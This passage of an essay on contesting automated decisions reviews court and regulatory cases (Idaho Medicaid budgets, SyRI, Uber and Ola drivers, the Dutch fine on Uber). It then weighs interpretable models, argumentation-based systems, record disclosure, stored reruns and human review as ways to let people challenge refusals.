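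Even a faithful explanation of K.C.'s own budget would not have revealed these faults, because they were in the records behind the dollar amounts. The faults mattered more because the state had weakened its system for correcting mistakes. Human reviewers had once raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered, but the state had abolished that review. An official hearing a later appeal could send a case back but could not change the budget.

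The court ruled that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", as the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* reported. Three months later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) gave everyone, including people outside the programme, the right to inspect and copy the budget methods, software and data, but did not cover one standardised test used in the assessments. In October, the same court's *K W et al v. Armstrong et al* (2016) gave preliminary approval to a settlement but still withheld final approval of the revised budget notice.

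### SyRI: a challenge to the law itself

In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system for detecting fraud involving benefits, taxes and labour law. SyRI combined data from several public bodies and flagged people for investigation. Civil society groups and a trade union sued the state. They could read the law that authorised SyRI, but the government refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. The state also had no duty to tell people individually that SyRI had flagged them.

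The court held that the law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The law permitted a serious intrusion without making the system open enough for anyone to check it, and the judges could not verify how the model worked or whether it discriminated. They did not decide whether being flagged counted as an automated decision under the GDPR.

The claimants won without showing that SyRI had flagged anyone by mistake, because they challenged the law rather than a particular result. The government did not appeal. A benefit claimant with only a refusal letter would have found this argument very hard to make, since it required evidence about how the state used data on large numbers of people.

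### Drivers against Uber and Ola

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three sets of claims by drivers from Britain and Portugal against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Several drivers had lost their income when Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud, and Uber gave them too little information about the evidence to check the accusation. A lower court had accepted in 2021 that Uber employees made these decisions, so the GDPR's rules on automated decisions did not apply.

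The appeal judges disagreed, because Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. For example, it had not made clear what qualifications the reviewers had. Placing the burden of proof on Uber helped the drivers, who could not know what happened inside its offices. The court ordered Uber to explain how it had reached the decisions, and ruled that trade secrets did not justify withholding the explanation altogether. Ola had to give drivers information about its fraud scores and earnings profiles.

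The drivers therefore won information they could use to argue further about whether they had committed fraud, but getting it took more litigation. In October 2023, a court in Amsterdam found that Uber had still not given two drivers enough information and put the accumulated penalties at 584,000 euros.

### The 825-million-euro fine

A separate complaint about Uber led to one of the largest fines under the GDPR. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French data protection regulator on behalf of Uber drivers in 2020 and added to the complaint in 2021. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* puts the number of drivers at 171. The Dutch regulator handled the case because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

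In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The software suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. It also suspended drivers for low customer ratings and, according to the regulator, removed them permanently if their ratings stayed low. The French regulator reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

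The regulator found that Uber had violated the rules by making prohibited automated decisions and by not telling drivers enough about them. A driver might learn from the app that he could no longer work, but he also needed to know how the automated process worked and what it could lead to.

Uber disputes both the facts and the amount. Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also argues that few people were affected, since it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. According to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber said in a written statement that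 the policies had been "discontinued years ago" and that it now offers human review and appeals. The regulator agrees that the violations have stopped.

The 825 million euro fine reflects Uber's turnover as well as the seriousness of the conduct. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) puts Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 at about 44.5 billion euros. The GDPR allows a fine of up to 4% of turnover, which would be about 1.78 billion euros, and Uber was fined about 1.85%. The published figures do not show how much of the fine was for each of the two violations.

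Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment. The dispute over permanent deactivations will probably depend on evidence of what Uber's staff did with each case, as it did in Amsterdam in 2023. Even if the courts uphold the fine, it will not replace the drivers' lost earnings. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

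### The grounds that won and lost

| Ground | Where it arose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the data or formula | Loomis, Houston, Idaho, Amsterdam | Loomis lost; the Houston teachers could go to trial; the people in Idaho and the drivers won access |
| Errors in the data | Idaho | Bad records behind the tool counted against the state |
| No real human review | Amsterdam, the Uber fine | The drivers won; Uber's appeal against the fine is pending |
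| No valid legal basis | SyRI | The court disallowed the law |
| Inadequate explanation | Idaho, Amsterdam, the Uber fine | The Idaho court rejected the notices; the Amsterdam court ordered a fuller explanation; Uber's appeal is pending |

Challenges based on secrecy were strongest when the claimants could also show that the output affected the decision. Loomis and the Houston teachers made similar complaints about a private company's trade secrets, but the teachers had documents linking their scores to dismissals. In the SCHUFA case, the court relied on evidence that lenders almost always followed the score. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal may therefore need the deployer's internal policies and statistics as much as an account of the model.

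None of these cases was decided by a mistake in one person's file, such as late payments that belonged to someone else with the same name. Such a mistake is often the simplest ground for reversing a decision, so a deployer that receives proof of one has little reason to fight in court.

Wider reviews of European decisions also suggest that explanation is only one of several grounds on which these disputes are decided. In 2022, the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed more than 70 court judgments, regulators' decisions and guidance documents on automated decisions. It found that the GDPR's general rules, such as those on lawfulness and transparency, often protected people even when Article 22 did not apply. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) examines disputes about explanations before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. It identifies recurring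 questions that come before the question of whether the decision was correct: which decisions the right covers, what an explanation must contain, and how to balance the right against other interests, such as trade secrets.

### Explanation modules and self-reports as evidence

The useful evidence in these disputes was internal policies, records of how the developers had built a tool, testimony from experts and staff, and the deployer's failure to show that a person had reviewed the decision. None of the five court disputes depended on the output of a post-hoc explanation method or a model's self-report, and the published accounts of the Uber fine mention neither.

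Timing partly explains this. Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME in the year of the Loomis judgment, and SHAP appeared a year later. The systems in these disputes also did not use language models to write their reasons. Courts may see more LIME and SHAP explanations, and more reasons written by language models, as deployers adopt them.

An explanation module such as SHAP might have shown a Houston teacher which students' results had lowered the rating most, and the teacher could then have checked whether those students were really in the class. But it could not have established that SAS had used the right results for everyone else in the state. In Idaho, comparing that year's calculation with the previous year's would have answered the plaintiffs' first question without a module. Even a perfect explanation of Uber's fraud model would not have shown whether an employee had looked at a driver's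 case.

### The disputes that never reach a court

Court judgments are a poor guide to how often explanations help. Suppose lenders wrongly refuse 1,000 people and send each of them an explanation. Of these applicants, 300 spot the error and get the lender to correct it, 690 give up, and 10 sue. The judgments would leave out the 300 explanations that worked and any of the 690 people who gave up because the letter reassured them. Even appeals to the organisation that made the decision can be rare, as with the Medicare Advantage refusals, and a lawsuit takes far more time and money.

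The cases that do reach judgment are also unusual. In 1984, George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the two sides usually settle when they can predict the result, so the cases that remain tend to be uncertain. A person with clear proof of an error may therefore settle, and the dispute may never appear in a law report.

The claimants also had unusual support. A union backed the Houston teachers, the ACLU represented the people in Idaho, and organisations helped the drivers in both Uber disputes. Before the Idaho case had ended, the court awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 for four years' work. Few people would spend that much to contest a refused loan, so the fact that these collective challenges succeeded does not mean that someone with the same evidence could have won alone.

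## What would make an automated decision contestable in practice?

The claimants in these disputes had to go to court to get the data, the formula or proof of a human review. A deployer can instead build access to these into its system, so a refused applicant can find a mistake and have it corrected without a lawyer. The most direct way is to use a model the applicant can check herself.

### Models that people can read

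Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that deployers should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody reading it can tell whether she is that person. The loan formula avoids this problem because the explanation is the calculation itself.

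Rudin rejected as a myth the common objection that simpler models make more mistakes when the data are meaningful measurements, such as age or income. Her best-known example is COMPAS, the program that scored Eric Loomis. It uses more than 130 factors, but three rules about a person's age and number of past crimes predict rearrest about as well. Loomis could have checked those rules himself. Rudin suspects that companies prefer opaque models partly because they could not profit from selling three rules.

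Newer evidence supports her in some settings. An explainable boosting machine adds up a separate score for each input, as the loan formula does, but lets each score follow a curve. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), such a model scored 0.843 at predicting heart disease, compared with 0.844 for the best opaque model. It processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while one of the opaque models took about 19 minutes.

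*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) found a wider gap when it compared models on four large collections of data sets. Explainable boosting machines were at most two percentage points less accurate than CatBoost, a widely used opaque model. But they trailed the best tabular foundation model, a network trained in advance to make predictions from tables of data, by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Logistic regression, which resembles the loan formula most closely, trailed it by 5.9 to 10.8 points. No model learned from more than 1,600 cases per data set, so the gaps could differ for a bank with millions of past loans.

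*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) measured how much predictive accuracy a lender loses by using an interpretable model. Given a random defaulter and a random person who repaid, both from Taiwanese credit card data, a plain scorecard ranked the defaulter as riskier about 72% of the time, compared with 78% for an opaque model. Adding an opaque correction to the scorecard closed the gap. But on data from four East African countries, where the task was to predict who had a bank account, some groups' results depended more on the correction than others'. The share of people for whom it contributed more than 30% of the result was 18 percentage points higher among rural people than urban people, and 32 points higher among people with at most primary schooling than among those with more. A lender using such a hybrid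 could therefore make its least checkable decisions about the people with the fewest means to dispute them.

In another compromise, by Eisenberg and colleagues, a foundation model picks out past cases that resemble the applicant, and a program uses them to adjust a weighted sum for her alone. This method came within 0.3 to 1.6 points of the best opaque model, and the sum does produce her score. But the weights don't show why the network picked those cases. An input with a weight of zero may still have influenced which cases it picked, so a letter stating that religion had no weight would not prove that religion made no difference. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) gets within 0.2% of an opaque model's accuracy by turning each prediction into a weighted average of past outcomes. An applicant could see which earlier borrowers counted against her,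 though not why the network rated them as similar to her.

A lender may also have to try several interpretable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on 216 data sets and found that none was consistently best for yes-or-no predictions. The methods that did the most to keep the model small took longer to train.

Each percentage point of lost accuracy means ten more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants. A readable model won't help most of those people, because an applicant who would have repaid can be refused on an accurate record and a correctly calculated score. It helps when the lender has applied a bad rule or miscalculated the score. It can also help an applicant find an error in their record, but only if they know what the record should contain. Idaho's budget formula was readable, but the faults were in the data behind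 it.

### Systems in which the reasons decide

Some applications include letters, medical reports and other free text, which a simple formula can't process. For these, Leonelli proposes using a language model only to extract the facts, and a Bayesian network, a diagram of facts linked by probabilities, to make the decision.

In Leonelli's example, a language model reads a benefit application and reports that the applicant is unemployed but may have a regular income. The network flags the conflict and has the model search again for evidence of income, such as bank statements. The model finds none, and the network calculates a 0.87 probability that she is eligible. If the agency refuses an applicant, she can check the facts one by one and challenge, for example, the number of months she has paid contributions.

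This exposes misread facts and badly written rules, but only if someone looks for them. Leonelli warns that the language model may regularly miss the wording that signals a condition, and the network would then reason correctly from false facts. Experts may also encode the law wrongly, and the tidy record could make the result more convincing than it should be. Leonelli presents the design as a research direction, with important parts still unsolved.

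Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, built a related system called ArgEval. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the policy documents and lists the possible decisions.
2. It writes arguments for and against each decision, gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1, and states when it applies.
3. For a particular case, a language model extracts the facts, and the system drops arguments that don't apply.
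4. A fixed formula combines the remaining arguments.

A claim starts with a base strength b. If the supporting arguments have a combined strength s and the opposing ones a combined strength a, the result is

b + (1 − b) × (s − a) if s is larger, or b − b × (a − s) if a is larger

In the loan case, with invented strengths, the claim "grant the loan" might start at 0.5. A steady income supports it at 0.4 and two late payments oppose it at 0.8, so its strength falls to 0.3. If the late payments belong to someone else, that argument is removed and the claim's strength rises to 0.7.

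The formula can also include facts the lender never considered. If the late payments are hers but date from months when her employer failed to pay her, she can add that as an argument against the late-payment argument. If her argument has a strength of 0.5, it halves the strength of the late-payment argument to 0.4, and "grant the loan" returns to 0.5. She and the lender may disagree about how strong her argument should be, but they can both identify that as the point in dispute.

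If the lender accepts the new argument, it can add the argument to the shared set, where it will apply to every later applicant with unpaid wages. Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatment recommendations for a brain tumour. ArgEval performed competitively with a reasoning model, and in a case study, correcting the arguments after one case substantially improved its results on others. A mistaken correction would also affect later decisions, so a lender would need someone to approve the changes.

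Henin and Le Métayer proposed an earlier tool, Algocate, in 2021, which generates evidence for and against a decision from a set of norms. Freiesleben and colleagues consider it hard to use because someone has to write all the norms in logical form and rank the arguments by strength. ArgEval uses a language model for much of this work, which saves labour but allows the model's mistakes into the rules.

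Even when a decision follows explicit rules, the refusal letter has to list every reason for the refusal. Otherwise, an applicant may fix the one problem listed and be refused again, as happened to the family in Arunkumar's study.

### Showing people the record

Disclosing the input data takes little effort and requires no explanation of the model, but the entries have to be specific. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment by the master's student Kerry Thornhill on Colorado's draft rules, gives the example of a rejected job applicant. If the employer says only that it considered "employment information", she has nothing to investigate. If it says it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can check the four months or question whether the employer counted the right jobs.

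A model with few inputs gives people less to check and fewer chances to make mistakes. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of the answers that go into COMPAS, more than half of the forms will contain an error. If the mistakes are independent, the share is about 73% for forms with 130 answers and 2% for forms with two.

People can miss errors in a record they are asked to confirm, because they skim forms and a bare total may mean nothing to them. Huang and Grote are therefore too optimistic when they write that confirming the record with the person guarantees that any error will come to light. An entry for "two late payments" is much more useful with the dates, the account and the name of the company that reported them.

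### Letting people run their own tests

Huang and Grote also propose that applicants should be able to change their inputs and see how the result changes. The loan applicant could ask for the result with no late payments, while someone who suspects discrimination could change only her race. The lender would no longer choose which counterfactual explanation an applicant gets.

Lenders have reasons to worry about this. If the loan applicant knew that her score was a weighted sum with four unknown numbers, she could work out the whole formula from her own score and three well-chosen test scores. A competitor could also copy an opaque model, though that would take many more queries. Query results can also leak sensitive information, and the methods for preventing this work only if the number of queries is limited. Huang and Grote therefore accept a limit, although it lowers the chance that someone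 finds what she needs. A lender could protect itself further by answering only "approved" or "refused", and the applicant could still learn that the late payments decided the result.

Applicants might also game the model. Someone who learned exactly how much debt counts against her could move some of it to a relative for a week. Huang and Grote note that well-off people are better placed to do this, so disclosing how the model works could increase inequality. Inputs that other companies report, such as payment history, are harder to game because the applicant can't rewrite them.

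With a limited number of queries, she could test her strongest suspicion first or try several different kinds of factor. Either way, she may not think of the right question. Kyle Behm knew he had bipolar disorder, but he might not have realised that it could affect a personality test. Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers who know the model, the law and earlier disputes, and so would know what to ask, as a doctor does when a patient has unexplained headaches. They acknowledge that this makes explanations considerably more expensive.

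### Rerunning the decision and comparing models

A test or a correction is of little use in contesting a decision unless the lender runs it on the model used for that decision. Suppose only one of the applicant's late payments turns out to be false, and the lender has since reduced the deduction for each from 8 points to 6. She now scores 60 under the current formula, which is enough for approval, but 58 under the formula used to refuse her, which is not. The original refusal therefore stands, although she could now get the loan by applying again.

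To settle this, the lender has to keep the data it used, the model version and the threshold for as long as someone can bring a challenge, which may be longer than the law requires it to keep logs. The loan formula and its threshold consist of only five numbers. A decision made by an outside provider's language model is harder to reproduce, because the provider may withdraw the model and the same prompt can produce different answers. If the language model only extracts facts and the lender stores them, the lender can rerun the rules exactly, even after the model is withdrawn.

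A rerun reproduces whatever was wrong with the model, so it can't show that the refusal depended on an arbitrary choice between equally good models. To show that, the lender has to train other models and report how many would have approved her. Similar models can disagree very often. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes two models that scored applicants to a selective American university. They performed similarly, and the only difference between them was that one was trained on an extra year of applications, yet they placed 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. A lender that promised a review after any such disagreement would have to review most of its files. It could instead limit reviews to cases where the models disagree about approval.

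### When human reviewers correct mistakes

An applicant with good evidence still needs a reviewer who will act on it. Reviewers may trust the software too much, a tendency known as automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A lender should expect few reversals if staff can confirm a refusal with one click but must write a report to reverse it.

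People also reject correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in about 45% of cases. The public followed wrong advice in only 9% of cases, and the cadets in 4%. Both kinds of error are counted as shares of all cases, so the difference may partly reflect how often the advice was correct.

Experiments may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting this bias used online workers, who judged things they knew little about and had no stake in. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own jobs.

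In the university admissions study, a rare test on real decisions, researchers randomly chose which of the two models' scores the admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. When the scores differed, the university admitted 4.4% of applicants if officers saw the higher score and 4.0% if they saw the lower one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The officers also read recommendation letters that the models had never received, and no score excluded anyone automatically. But the result is also consistent with a difference of up to about 1.1 percentage points, which would be large when so few people get in, and the study doesn't show that the officers' decisions were right.

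The paper reviews earlier studies with mixed results on human oversight of algorithms. De-Arteaga and co-authors found that staff screening calls about child welfare were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In another study of call screening, Cheng and co-authors found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward was 20% under the algorithm alone, and that staff reduced it to 9%. But Albright found that judges in Kentucky more often overrode a recommended default to impose harsher bail conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white ones. Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

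Reviewers need the authority to change a decision, which Idaho's appeal officials did not have, but having it doesn't guarantee that they will use it well. They also need information that the software lacked, such as the applicant's own documents, and enough time to read it. Thornhill asks for records, made at the time, of what the reviewer considered, and for protection from avoidable harm while a challenge is pending. Such records would have helped settle whether Uber's staff had really reviewed the drivers' cases. A lender could also test its reviewers by slipping in files with known errors and counting how many they catch.

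### Contesting a decision or the whole system

Researchers disagree about how much a person should be able to contest. Alfrink and co-authors published a framework for "contestable AI by design" in 2023. Its definition, quoted by Huang and Grote, centres on human intervention within "a procedural relationship between decision-subjects and human controllers" and also covers unjust or illegitimate uses of a system. Moreira and co-authors' 2025 formal account is also broad and, according to Freiesleben and colleagues, includes risk analysis and accountability as well as reversing decisions.

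Huang and Grote and Freiesleben and colleagues all prefer a narrower definition that concerns a single decision. That is enough for someone whose file includes a namesake's late payments, but it doesn't help someone who thinks 8 points per late payment is too harsh, since every rerun will produce the same refusal. She needs a way to challenge the lender's policy, which a reviewer handling one file probably can't change.

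### The loan applicant's challenge

A lender that combined these elements might handle the invented application as follows.

| Step | What happens | What the applicant learns |
|---|---|---|
| Record check, before scoring | The lender shows her income, her debts and two late payments, with the dates and the account | The account is not hers |
| Refusal letter | The lender sends the full sum: 40 + 36 − 16 − 10 = 50 | The late payments cost her 16 points |
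| Her own tests | She enters one late payment, then none | One still means refusal; none means approval |
| Evidence | The card company confirms that the account belongs to a namesake | She can prove that both entries are false |
| Review | An employee with the power to reverse the refusal reruns the stored formula on the old record and the corrected one | Her score was 50 and should have been 66 |

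The record check would let her catch the mistake before the lender refused her. It would work just as well with an opaque model, because she only has to recognise that the account isn't hers. If she clicked through the form without reading it, she could still catch the mistake in the letter.

Her own tests would be unlikely to reveal the false late payments on her record, because she has always paid on time and has no reason to try an application without them. Once she has seen the record, though, the tests can show her that disproving one entry won't be enough. If she could disprove only one, disagreement between models might still get her a review.

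The lender also has to tell the credit bureau what it found. Otherwise the namesake's account stays on her file, and the next lender will see the same two late payments.
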